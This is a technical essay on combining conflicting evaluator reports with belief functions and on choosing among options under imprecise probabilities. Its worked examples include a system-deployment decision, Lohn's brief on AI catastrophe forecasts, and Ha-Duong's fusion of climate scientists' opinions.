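Dividing each mass among the members of its set in every possible way produces a credal set. An event's belief and plausibility are its lowest and highest probabilities in the credal set. To compute an option's lower expectation, which is also its Choquet integral with respect to belief, the agent takes the worst payoff within each set that has mass and averages these payoffs, weighted by the masses.

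### Discounting A and B

Shafer's discounting multiplies every mass by a reliability factor r and moves the remainder to Ω, the set of all states:

m′(S) = r·m(S) for every S other than Ω, and m′(Ω) = r·m(Ω) + 1 − r.

Suppose A is 80% reliable and B is 60% reliable. A's report of 0.02 becomes 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 for a fault, 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784 for no fault, and 0.2 for "unknown". B's report of 0.30 becomes 0.18, 0.42 and 0.40.

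For a single evaluator, this is the contamination model from the previous section, with e = 1 − r. A's discounted report allows a fault probability from 0.016 to 0.216. An organization that used only A and took the worst case would hold back, because restricting is worth −0.32 at the upper end.

To combine the two reports, the organization multiplies each of A's masses by each of B's and assigns each product to the intersection of the two sets those masses were assigned to.

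| | B: fault, 0.18 | B: no fault, 0.42 | B: unknown, 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fault, 0.016 | 0.003, fault | 0.007, conflict | 0.006, fault |
| A: no fault, 0.784 | 0.141, conflict | 0.329, no fault | 0.314, no fault |
| A: unknown, 0.20 | 0.036, fault | 0.084, no fault | 0.080, unknown |

The products add up to 0.045 for a fault, 0.727 for no fault, 0.080 for unknown and 0.148 for conflict. Conflict arises where A's set and B's set have no state in common. In general, if m₁ and m₂ are the two mass functions, the conflict is

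K = Σ m₁(S)·m₂(T), over all pairs with no common state.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest:

m(E) = [Σ m₁(S)·m₂(T), over all pairs whose common part is E] / (1 − K).

Yager's rule omits the division and adds the conflict to the unknown, so that

m(Ω) = m₁(Ω)·m₂(Ω) + K.

| Rule | Fault | No fault | Unknown | Plausibility of a fault | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
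| Dempster | 0.053 | 0.853 | 0.094 | 0.147 | Restrict |
| Yager | 0.045 | 0.727 | 0.228 | 0.273 | Hold back |

The cautious choice uses the plausibility of a fault as its probability. Restricting is worth 1.06 at a plausibility of 0.147 and −1.46 at 0.273. The two rules differ only in how they treat a conflict of 0.148, but this difference changes the action.

Dempster's rule suits an organization that is confident in its reliability factors and concludes from a contradiction only that certain reports cannot both be right, while Yager's rule suits one that takes a contradiction as a sign that it trusted the evaluators too much. But the result of Yager's rule can depend on the order of combination. Suppose two evaluators are certain of a fault, a third is certain there is none, and the organization discounts none of them. Combining the two who agree and then adding the third leaves it unknown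 whether there is a fault. Combining two who disagree has the same result, but adding the other evaluator who is certain of a fault then makes the organization certain too. Computing the conflict among all three in one step avoids this dependence on order.

The reliability factors matter as much as the rule. If A were 60% reliable and B 80%, the conflict would be the same, but Dempster's rule would give a plausibility of 0.213, and the organization would hold back under either rule.

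### Evidence against what starting point?

With A alone, the cautious organization held back because the plausibility of a fault was 0.216. Oddly, combining A's estimate with B's by Dempster's rule lowered the plausibility to 0.147, even though B's estimate is fifteen times A's.

This happens because the mass function treats B's 0.30 as 30 parts of evidence for a fault and 70 parts against. If both evaluators were fully reliable, Dempster's rule would give a fault probability of 0.009, as would Bayes' rule with independent evidence and a prior of one half. But if B started from a base rate of 0.10 and ended at 0.30, B found evidence for a fault.

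An organization that knows the base rate can remove it from each report before discounting. With a base rate of 0.10, A's evidence alone would move even odds to a probability of 0.155, and B's to 0.794. The organization discounts these two numbers and uses Dempster's rule to combine them with the base rate, which it treats as a third, fully reliable source. The base rate puts no mass on "unknown", so the result is a single probability, 0.064, at which deploying is best. The same two reports and reliabilities have now led to all three actions.

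When some mass remains unknown, an expected-utility maximizer needs a way to turn it into probabilities. Philippe Smets proposed dividing the mass of each set equally among its states to get the pignistic probability (from the Latin for a bet). As Denœux explains, Smets wanted beliefs to stay imprecise but bets to follow probabilities, so that no series of bets could guarantee the agent a loss. For A and B, the pignistic probability is 0.100 under Dempster's rule and 0.159 under Yager's, and restricting is best under both.

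However, the equal division depends on how the organization lists the states. If it distinguishes three kinds of fault, three quarters of the unknown mass goes to faults instead of half. The probability of a fault under Yager's rule then rises from 0.159 to 0.216, and the organization holds back, although it has learned nothing new about the system.

### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Lohn's brief, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in May 2026, applies these tools to a much larger disagreement. In a forecasting study, a "concerned" group put the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.25, and a "skeptical" group put it at 0.001, a 250-fold difference. Lohn suggests that some of this gap may come from people using one number to answer several questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence for it is, and whether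 anything rules it out.

Lohn therefore wants each forecaster to give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will occur, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. The concerned group's 0.25 could then stand for (0.25, 0.75, 0) if the forecasters claim to know everything relevant, or for (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) if they claim to know almost nothing. The two groups might even be equally certain that a catastrophe will occur, since (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) for the skeptics and (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) for the concerned group give the same probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25 as before. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they do not know.

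That is arithmetically possible, but the study gives some reason to doubt it. Its concerned forecasters pointed to cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others extinct, whereas its skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Lohn infers that the groups probably differ in belief as well. The probability also depends on the conversion used. Smets's equal division would turn (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) into 0.499 instead of 0.25. An analyst who knows a forecaster's probability and one of the triplet's three numbers therefore can't work out the other two without also knowing which conversion the forecaster had in mind.

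Lohn illustrates combination with two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. The table gives the combined belief and plausibility for three interpretations of those remainders.

| Reading of the remainder | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.32 to 1 | 0.32 to 1 |
| Evidence that no catastrophe will occur | 0.042 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
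| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 0.078 to 0.58 | 0.076 to 0.59 |

If the rest of each expert's mass is ignorance, the experts have some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, so their beliefs reinforce each other without conflict. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the conflict is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29, and the rules disagree about the plausibility by a factor of more than seven. At 30% reliability the conflict falls to 0.026 and the rules nearly agree, but only because about half of the mass is unknown. Someone with the organization's payoffs who acted on these plausibilities would hold back in five of the six cases and deploy in the sixth.

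The figure of 0.042 is right if both experts began at even odds, the same unstated assumption as before. If they had begun at a base rate of 0.10, both reports would be evidence for a catastrophe, and Bayes' rule would combine them to 0.28.

Lohn calls it "an important shortcoming" that there are several combination rules, which can lead to strange and varied results. Lohn also acknowledges that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to quantify the unknowable. Experts may report them less accurately than probabilities, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities, or more accurately, if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of the expert's claim. Nobody can test which, because there have been no catastrophes to score. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication, and he recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask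 how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

A high plausibility is a poor basis for action. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that motivate more aggressive policy. But ignorance gives a high plausibility to every outcome that nobody has investigated, including a disaster caused by the aggressive policy itself. To compare two policies, an agent needs to know how the evidence differs between them.

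### Sixteen climate scientists

*Hierarchical fusion of expert opinions in the Transferable Belief Model* (Ha-Duong, 2008) gave the method a more demanding test on real opinions, combining the views of 16 leading American climate scientists whom Granger Morgan and David Keith had interviewed for a 1995 study. Each had given a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming of the planet's surface if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. The standard range had long been 1.5 to 4.5°C. One scientist was certain that the figure was below 1.5°C, while three others allowed for anything from slight cooling to warming well above 6°C.

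The scientists shared data and models, so their opinions were not independent. They contradicted each other, and Ha-Duong had no record he could use to estimate anyone's reliability. He also didn't want a theory to gain weight just because more of the interviewees held it.

He therefore sorted the scientists into four schools of thought and combined their opinions in two stages. Within a school he used the cautious conjunction, which Thierry Denœux devised for sources that share evidence. It breaks each opinion into elementary pieces of evidence and, where two experts have the same piece, keeps the stronger version instead of adding the two. For example, if two witnesses who are each 80% reliable both accuse Mustard, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 in his guilt. The cautious conjunction leaves it at 0.80, which is right if both are repeating the same rumour.

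Ha-Duong combined the schools by disjunction, which assigns each product of masses to the union of the two sets instead of their intersection. This assumes only that at least one school is right. Contradictions between schools therefore widen the range of possibilities but cannot leave it empty.

He also replaced each scientist's probabilities with the least informative mass function that yields those probabilities when each mass is divided equally among the outcomes it covers. For example, Evaluator B's 0.30 would become 0.40 for "no fault" and 0.60 for "unknown".

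| Method | Below 1.5°C | 1.5 to 4.5°C | Above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 0.23–0.24 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Dempster's rule on the probabilities, each expert 80% reliable | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Two-stage method on the less informative masses | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–0.61 |

Under Dempster's rule, the standard range came out almost certain, and the probability of high sensitivity rounded to 0.00. Ha-Duong considers this much too confident, since the rule treats 16 overlapping opinions as 16 separate bodies of evidence. The result also depended heavily on the experts' assumed reliability, which he had no data to set. Reducing it from 80% to 50% for each expert raised the probability of a sensitivity below 1.5°C about fourfold.

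The two-stage method avoids false precision but yields little information. It gives no appreciable belief to any of the three ranges and full plausibility to two of them, so its only informative number is the 0.61. Even that number depends on how the scientists are grouped, and Ha-Duong grouped them by the shape of their answers. When he merged two of the four schools, the plausibility of a sensitivity above 4.5°C fell from 0.61 to 0.15. He recommends forming the schools from publications, interview transcripts or the experts' own knowledge of their field.

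The method also failed when he applied it to the scientists' original probabilities. The probabilities within the larger schools conflicted so much that those schools had almost no influence on the result. The combined belief in a sensitivity below 1.5°C was 0.79, which was the opinion of the one scientist who formed a school alone.

Ha-Duong compared the 1995 opinions with research up to 2007. By then, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considered a sensitivity below 1.5°C very unlikely, but values above 4.5°C remained quite plausible in several studies. The two-stage result had left the high values open, unlike Dempster's rule. But it had also kept the low values fully plausible, because one expert in 16 was certain of them. Giving every school equal standing protects a minority view whether or not it turns out to be right.

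### Nearly complete disagreement

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is an example that Lotfi Zadeh published in 1979. Two experts consider three possible causes of a failure. One gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0 and 0.1, and the other gives 0, 0.9 and 0.1. Each expert rules out the cause the other thinks most likely, so they agree only on the third, with a product of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The conflict is the remaining 0.99. Dempster's rule divides the 0.01 by 1 − 0.99, which is also 0.01, so the organization becomes certain of a cause that both experts thought improbable.

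Defenders can reply that the conclusion follows from the premises. If both experts are completely reliable, the first two causes are impossible, and Bayes' rule would also leave only the third. The error is in assuming complete reliability, and a conflict of 0.99 is strong evidence against that assumption. Ha-Duong shows that with a reliability factor of 0.8, belief in the third cause drops to 0.105, while the other two get about 0.39 each.

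This reply works only if the discount is large enough. With a reliability factor of 0.999, Dempster's rule still gives the third cause 0.85. Yager's rule is safer here even without a discount, since it gives the third cause 0.01 and leaves 0.99 unknown. An organization that uses Dempster's rule should therefore check the conflict before the answer. The conflict of 0.148 between A and B is unremarkable by comparison.

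### Evidence that the evaluators share

Dempster's rule multiplies masses, which is correct only if one source's reliability is independent of the other's. Yager's rule treats conflict differently but also multiplies masses, so it makes the same assumption. Measured correlations between evaluators' errors, such as those among language-model judges, show how often this assumption fails.

Lohn recommends an alternative, logarithmic pooling, when experts have read the same evidence and interpret it differently. It uses geometric averaging, as log-odds pooling does, but on masses instead of probabilities. For the two experts with 30% reliability, it gives (0.052, 0.248, 0.7), so their combined belief no longer rises above what either had alone. Cattaneo, in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, instead chooses the least specific of the combinations with the least conflict.

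| Combination of A and B | Belief in a fault | Plausibility | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.053 | 0.147 | Restrict |
| Cautious conjunction, rescaled | 0.084 | 0.270 | Hold back |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.059 | 0.370 | Hold back |

If A and B worked from the same data, the 0.147 is too low and the organization has no good reason to restrict instead of holding back. But if their evidence is separate, the last two rows leave some of it out.

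### Proof and probability

Judea Pearl raised a deeper objection in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He argued that belief functions have trouble representing incomplete knowledge, especially if-then statements, and that the usual ways of encoding such statements lead to counterintuitive conclusions, for instance in reasoning by cases.

Suppose a system comes from supplier X or supplier Y. One report, which is 90% reliable, states that everything from X has a fault. A separate report, also 90% reliable, states the same about Y. Once the organization learns which supplier it is, its belief in a fault is 0.90 in either case. Before then, Dempster's rule gives a belief of only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This cannot happen with ordinary probabilities, because a probability of 0.90 in both cases means 0.90 overall.

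Pearl (1999) later gave the best reply to his own objections in *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, where he reads belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim. On this reading 0.81 is correct, because without knowing the supplier the organization can prove a fault only if both reports are reliable. Pearl found that this interpretation resolved his difficulties and identified the applications where belief functions are useful. A court that may convict only on proof is plausibly one of them. But an organization that loses 90 whenever a deployed system is faulty needs the probability of the fault, because it bears the loss whether or not anyone could have proved the fault.

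The distinction matters when plausibility is used as a cautious figure. For a single mass function, belief and plausibility bound the probabilities in a credal set. Lohn warns that the combined values need not bound the true probability when the evidence conflicts. For example, after discounting, A's report gives a range of fault probabilities from 0.016 to 0.216, and B's gives 0.18 to 0.58. If both ranges contain the true probability, it lies between 0.18 and 0.216. Dempster's rule gives a range of 0.053 to 0.147, which is entirely below B's range.

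Defenders of the theory answer that Dempster's rule was meant to combine evidence, not to intersect ranges of probabilities. Denœux stresses that belief functions and imprecise probabilities are separate theories with different rules for conditioning. The answer is fair, but it doesn't give 0.147 the guarantee that a worst-case rule needs. If the organization takes the discounted ranges as limits on the true probability, it should keep the range 0.18 to 0.216. Restricting could then be worth as little as −0.32, so the cautious choice is not to restrict.

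## Choosing an option when a set of probabilities remains

However the organization arrives at a set of probabilities, it still has to choose an option. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main rules for doing this. Some rank the options from best to worst, while others only exclude options and may leave the organization with several.

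### Seven rules on one interval

Gamma-maximin, the cautious rule of the earlier examples, selects the option with the highest lower expectation. Gamma-maximax selects the one with the highest upper expectation. Hurwicz's rule, which bears the name of the economist Leonid Hurwicz, is a compromise between them. An agent that gives the worst case a weight of w scores each option by

w × lower expectation + (1 − w) × upper expectation,

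which over the interval from 0.02 to 0.30 is 8 − 28w for deploying, 3.6 − 5.6w for restricting and 0 for holding back.

Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret at a given p is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best option. At p = 0.02, deploying is best, and the regret is 4.4 for restricting and 8 for holding back. At p = 0.30, holding back is best, and the regret is 20 for deploying and 2 for restricting. Each option's regret is largest at one end of the interval because regret is a convex function of p.

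The other three rules only exclude options. Interval dominance excludes an option if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. Maximality, which Walley favoured, excludes an option if a single rival has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, excludes an option unless it maximizes expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities*, a post on the M-Phi blog, points out that the last two rules differ only in the order of two phrases: maximality excludes an option if there is a rival that is better for every distribution, while E-admissibility excludes it if for every distribution there is a rival that is better, which can be a different rival each time.

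| Rule | Deploy | Restrict | Hold back | Result for 0.02–0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin (lower expectation) | −20 | −2 | 0 | Hold back |
| Gamma-maximax (upper expectation) | 8 | 3.6 | 0 | Deploy |
| Hurwicz (score) | 8 − 28w | 3.6 − 5.6w | 0 | Deploy if w is below 0.196, restrict up to 0.643, then hold back |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 20 | 4.4 | 8 | Restrict |
| Interval dominance | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No decision |
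| Maximality | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No decision |
| E-admissibility | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No decision |

Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, consider Gamma-maximin too pessimistic and note that Ellsberg suggested a compromise like Hurwicz's. But here, choosing the weight w amounts to choosing a probability. All three options are at their worst at p = 0.30 and at their best at p = 0.02, so the Hurwicz score equals the expected utility at p = 0.02 + 0.28w. The switching points of 0.196 and 0.643 correspond to the break-even probabilities of 0.075 and 0.20. An organization that picks a value for w is therefore weighing A against B, even if it had declined to do so.

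### Where the permissive rules differ

Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility agree on A and B only because none of them excludes any option. They give different results in Troffaes's example of six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70.

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected payoff | Rules that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | All three |
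| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | All three |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | All three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance and maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance only |

All three rules exclude bet 4, because it is worth at most 2.30 and bet 5 always pays more than that. Bet 6 is worse than bet 1 at every permitted chance of heads. Interval dominance still allows bet 6, because it compares one bet's best case with another's worst case, even though the two cases require different probabilities. No single other bet beats bet 5 at every permitted chance of heads, but bet 5 is never the best choice, because at every chance of heads at least one of bets 1, 2 and 3 is worth 2.40 or more, which is more than bet 5 pays.

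Troffaes proves that this nesting holds in general, so every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. The Gamma-maximax choice is always E-admissible, because it is the best option under the distribution that gives it its highest expectation. The Gamma-maximin choice is always maximal, since a rival that beat it under every distribution would also have a higher lower expectation. But it need not be E-admissible. Gamma-maximin and minimax regret both select bet 5, whose maximum regret is 0.53, compared with 0.60 for bet 3.

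Bet 5 is a poor choice for an agent that can randomize, because taking bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 with probability 0.8 has an expected payoff of 2.40 on both heads and tails. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Levi, proves more generally that if the credal set is closed and convex and an option is not E-admissible, some mixture of E-admissible options beats that option under every distribution in the set. Walley had already shown that maximality and E-admissibility coincide for such a set when the agent can choose any mixture of its options.

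This makes E-admissibility the better rule for an agent that can and will randomize. An agent that cannot randomize, for example because a regulator requires it to justify its action, does not have this reason to exclude bet 5.

### Two reports with nothing between them

The theorem requires a convex set, and the set containing only A's 0.02 and B's 0.30 is not convex. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, also picture a credal set as a committee of experts. An option is maximal if, for each rival, at least one member supports it over that rival, even if the supporting member differs between rivals. It is E-admissible if a single member supports it over every rival. On a committee of A and B, restricting is maximal because A prefers it to holding back and B prefers it to deploying, but it is not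 E-admissible because neither ranks it first.

E-admissibility excludes restricting even though no random mixture of deploying and holding back beats it under both reports. If the organization deploys with probability t and otherwise holds back, the expected value is 8t if A is right and −20t if B is right. Restricting is worth 3.6 if A is right and −2 if B is right, so the mixture would beat it under both reports only if t were both above 0.45 and below 0.10, which is impossible.

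Restricting becomes E-admissible once the set includes the values between the two reports. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) note in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* that Levi's definition of E-admissibility assumed a convex set, although their version does not. An organization that excludes restricting by considering only the two reports rejects the option it would choose if it gave A and B equal weight.

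There is also a case against convexity. Suppose A and B agree that hardware faults and software faults are independent, but A gives each a probability of 0.02 and B gives each 0.30. An equal mixture of their distributions gives each fault a probability of 0.16 and both together 0.045, whereas independence requires 0.16², or about 0.026. The mixture therefore contains a correlation that both evaluators deny. An organization whose choice depends on that correlation may have good reason to exclude the mixtures. This objection does not apply when the choice involves only one fault. The other rules in the first table give the same results with or without the mixtures, because they depend only on the ends of the interval.

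### Hedging by mixing

For A and B, Gamma-maximin leads to the same choices as maximizing expected utility with B's probability. Deploying and restricting both do worse when there is a fault, so every lower expectation is the expected utility at p = 0.30. A could have reported 0.001 or 0.29 instead of 0.02 without changing the result.

That changes when the options do worst in different states. Suppose the system is already in use, so the organization can no longer hold it back but can repair it. Repairing loses 4 if there was no fault and gains 16 if there was one, so its expected value is −4(1 − p) + 16p, or −4 + 20p. The lower expectation of repairing is −3.6, at A's end of the interval, and the lower expectation of restricting is −2, at B's end.

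A fair coin could also decide between restricting and repairing. The coin toss has an expected utility of ½[(4 − 20p) + (−4 + 20p)], which is 0 at every p. Gamma-maximin ranks it above either option alone because its worst-case expected utility is 0, compared with −2 for restricting and −3.6 for repairing. No single probability can produce this strict preference, because the coin toss would be worth the average of the two options, which cannot exceed the better one. At p = 0.20 both options are worth 0, so an expected-utility maximizer would be indifferent between them and the coin toss.

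Troffaes describes Gamma-maximin as the best an agent can do in a game against nature, which picks the distribution that minimizes the agent's expected gain. The coin toss is the agent's best strategy in this game, and p = 0.20 is nature's. But in the original problem, nature can do no better than B's 0.30, and the agent has no reason to hedge.

How much the coin toss protects the organization is debatable. With a single system, the coin leads to one action, which may be the wrong one. The average of 0 includes a loss of 16 if the organization restricts a faulty system and a loss of 4 if it repairs a sound one. The organization must also commit to the coin's result in advance, because if the coin lands on repairing, it would rather restrict, since the lower expectation of repairing is below that of restricting. An organization with a hundred copies of the system could actually hedge by restricting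 fifty and repairing fifty.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave Gamma-maximin its axiomatic foundation in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). They kept the background axioms of Schmeidler's theory of capacities, such as transitivity and continuity, but weakened its independence axiom further and added an axiom that expresses a preference for hedging.

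Their weaker axiom, certainty independence, requires only that two options keep their order when each is mixed with the same sure payoff. The example satisfies this axiom. Mixing restricting and repairing equally with a sure 0 changes their lower expectations from −2 and −3.6 to −1 and −1.8, so restricting still ranks higher. Mixing each option equally with restricting reverses the order, because restricting stays at −2 while the mixture of repairing and restricting has a lower expectation of 0. This reversal violates full independence but not certainty independence, because restricting isn't a sure payoff.

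Under the other new axiom, uncertainty aversion, an agent that is indifferent between two options likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent that satisfies all the axioms acts as if it had a utility function and a single closed, convex set of probability distributions, and chose the option with the highest minimum expected utility over that set.

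Certainty independence is weaker than Schmeidler's comonotonic independence, since a sure payoff is comonotonic with every option. Gamma-maximin can therefore represent sets of probabilities that no capacity can, such as the one built from evaluators C and D. It cannot represent a taste for ambiguity because it requires uncertainty aversion.

An agent can give up independence and still avoid a sure loss from betting. Schervish and colleagues show that an agent who follows Gamma-maximin, maximality or E-admissibility, and accepts a bet only when declining it is inadmissible, never accepts a Dutch book, a collection of bets that together lose whatever happens. Each bet the agent accepts has a positive expected value under every distribution in the set, so the sum of the bets does too and cannot be negative in every state. The classic argument that bettors need precise probabilities to avoid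 a sure loss therefore does not rule out any of these three rules.

Schervish and colleagues count the loss of independence against Gamma-maximin because that loss leads to incoherent plans in some multi-step problems. E-admissibility keeps a version of independence. If neither of two options is E-admissible, no mixture of them is, because under each distribution the mixture is worth no more than the better option.

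### What the decisive rules overlook

Gamma-maximin compares options only by their lowest expected values, so it can give up a large gain to avoid a small loss. Suppose nine evaluators report 0.02 and only B reports 0.30. If the organization keeps the whole interval, it still holds back, which is better than restricting by 2 if B is right and worse by 3.6 if the other nine are right. An organization that finds this unreasonable can narrow its set of probabilities, but then it makes the judgement about B before applying the rule, and the rule contributes little.

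Minimax regret does take account of the size of gains and losses. Its weakness is that its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose the organization had a fourth option, rebuilding the system, which loses 5 if there was no fault and gains 35 if there was one. Rebuilding is worth −5 + 40p.

| Option | Regret at p = 0.02 | Regret at p = 0.30 | Largest regret without rebuilding | Largest regret with rebuilding |
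|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 27 | 20 | 27 |
| Restrict | 4.4 | 9 | 4.4 | 9 |
| Hold back | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Rebuild | 12.2 | 0 | | 12.2 |

The organization rejects rebuilding because it has a larger regret than restricting or holding back. But listing it changes the choice from restricting to holding back, because rebuilding raises the best result available at p = 0.30 and so increases the regret of restricting. Anyone who draws up the list can exploit this by adding an option that nobody intends to take. Under Gamma-maximin, by contrast, each option's score does not depend on the other options.

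If rebuilding is a genuine possibility, it is reasonable for regret to depend on it, but the resulting choice to hold back is hard to defend. Once rebuilding is available, holding back is never the best option, because rebuilding beats it when p is above 0.125 and deploying or restricting beats it when p is below 0.20. Restricting with probability 2/3 and rebuilding with probability 1/3 is worth exactly 1 at every p, so it always beats holding back. Gamma-maximin also selects holding back if the organization has to pick a single option, but it selects this mixture if mixtures are possible.

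The M-Phi post tests the rules differently. An agent gives the first of two states a probability between 0.3 and 0.4 and must choose a decision rule before facing a choice among three options. The options' payoffs are drawn at random, with every combination equally likely. The rules tested include Gamma-maximin, Hurwicz's rule, interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, and each ranks maximizing expected utility with a probability of 0.35 for the first state above itself.

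For Gamma-maximin, the reason is that an agent who applies it to one problem at a time assumes the probability most harmful to each option, sometimes 0.3 and sometimes 0.4. Only one probability can be true across all the problems, so the separate worst cases add up to more caution than the overall worst case justifies. This objection is serious for an organization that makes many varied decisions of similar size, but weaker for one that makes a single large decision, where errors do not average out. The result for the permissive rules also depends on the agent choosing at random among the options they allow. An agent with a sensible way of breaking ties could do better.

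### Breaking ties between permitted options

When a permissive rule excludes no options, it correctly shows that the set of probabilities does not settle the decision, but the organization still has to act. Levi used E-admissibility as a first step, then applied other criteria, such as security, to the options that passed. If the most secure option is the one with the highest lower expectation, the organization ends up holding back.

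Jansen and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the set each option is best for. Deploying is best on an interval of width 0.055, restricting on one of width 0.125 and holding back on one of width 0.10. By this measure restricting has the broadest support, with 45% of the total width. However, an option's share of the width is not the probability that it is best, and the shares depend on how the set is described. If the organization used the odds of a fault instead of its probability, holding back would have the broadest support.

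They also propose a criterion between maximality and E-admissibility. An option is maximal if, for each rival, some distribution in the set makes it at least as good as that rival. Their criterion also limits how far apart these distributions can be. In the rebuilding example, holding back does at least as well as rebuilding when p is at most 0.125, and at least as well as restricting when p is at least 0.20. It therefore passes only if the organization allows the two probabilities to be 0.075 apart. The criterion is most useful to an agent that will not randomize but is uneasy about choosing an option that is not best under any single distribution.

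### Computing the choice

When only one probability is unknown, the agent can usually just check both ends of its interval. When there are many states, the agent can use linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of the states, and the constraints are the limits that define the set, such as "the probability of a fault is at most 0.30". The smallest expected utility of an option under these constraints is its lower expectation, and the largest is its upper expectation.

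| Rule | Linear programs for n options | What each program finds |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | n | An option's lower expectation |
| Gamma-maximax | n | An option's upper expectation |
| Hurwicz, interval dominance | 2n | Both |
| Maximality | n² − n | The smallest advantage of one option over another |
| Minimax regret | n² − n | The largest advantage of one option over another |
| E-admissibility | n | A distribution under which an option beats or ties all others |

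To find an option's largest regret, the agent needs the largest gap between it and the best alternative, which may change with p. The agent can find each rival's largest advantage over the option separately and take the greatest, because the order of the two maxima does not matter. Deploying's largest advantage over restricting is 4.4 and holding back's is 2, so restricting's largest regret is 4.4. The agent can also use these largest advantages to check maximality, since one option's smallest advantage over another is minus the other's largest advantage over it. Restricting's largest advantage over holding back is 3.6, which is positive, so holding back does not beat restricting at every p in the set.

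With ten options, maximality takes 90 programs and interval dominance takes 20. Troffaes recommends running interval dominance first, because any option it excludes would also fail maximality and E-admissibility. E-admissibility takes fewer programs than maximality, but each is larger because it has an extra constraint for each rival option. The method of Decadt and colleagues also handles non-convex sets by splitting them into convex pieces, which the agent checks one at a time.

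Mixtures make the calculation harder for some rules. Utkin and Augustin show that a single linear program finds the best mixture under Gamma-maximin. In their example, the states are numbered 1 to 3, and an expert judges that the expected state number is at most 2 and that state 3 has a probability of at most 0.3. One action yields 6, 3 and 1 in the three states, and the other yields 2, 7 and 4. Their lower expectations are 3 and 2, but taking the first action with probability 5/8 and the second otherwise raises the lower expectation to 3.79.

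Under Hurwicz's rule, the agent has to solve a separate optimization problem for each corner of the credal set and keep the best result. This is because a mixture's upper expectation can be lower than that of every action in it, but never higher than the highest of them. With a weight of 0.6 on the worst case, the best mixture in the same example takes the first action with probability 8/9 and scores 4.29, compared with 4.2 for the first action alone.

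### The dispute over maximality in August 2026

Anthony DiGiovanni's work on the far future made maximality the subject of a public dispute. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argued that people should hold indeterminate beliefs where their information does not warrant a definite probability. He later combined this view with maximality and concluded that wanting to do the most good for everyone, now and in the future, gives people no reason to prefer one strategy to another, because no strategy is better than another under all the plausible probabilities. The EA Forum invited replies during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), held from 17 to 23 August.

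Magnus Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that maximality lets any single member of the set block a preference that all the others support. If one distribution slightly favours an option and all the others strongly favour its rival, the rule ranks neither option above the other. Very weak evidence can then settle the choice by removing that one distribution from the set. Suppose the organization has only two options, restricting and holding back. If its set runs from 0.02 to 0.199, restricting is worth at least 0.02 under every member, and maximality excludes holding back. If the upper end is 0.201, restricting is worth between −0.02 and 3.6, and the organization may do either. Few people could defend choosing 0.199 over 0.201, and Vinding adds that advocates of such sets admit that the boundaries are vague.

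Other rules also change their recommendation near a threshold. Expected utility switches from restricting to holding back as p passes 0.20, and Gamma-maximin does so as the upper end of the set passes 0.20. But an expected-utility maximizer is almost indifferent near the switch, whereas maximality lets an agent give up a possible gain of 3.6 to avoid a possible loss of 0.02. Maximality makes no distinction between this choice and one with equal amounts on both sides. This is the most persuasive part of Vinding's case, and it would apply even if the boundaries were sharp.

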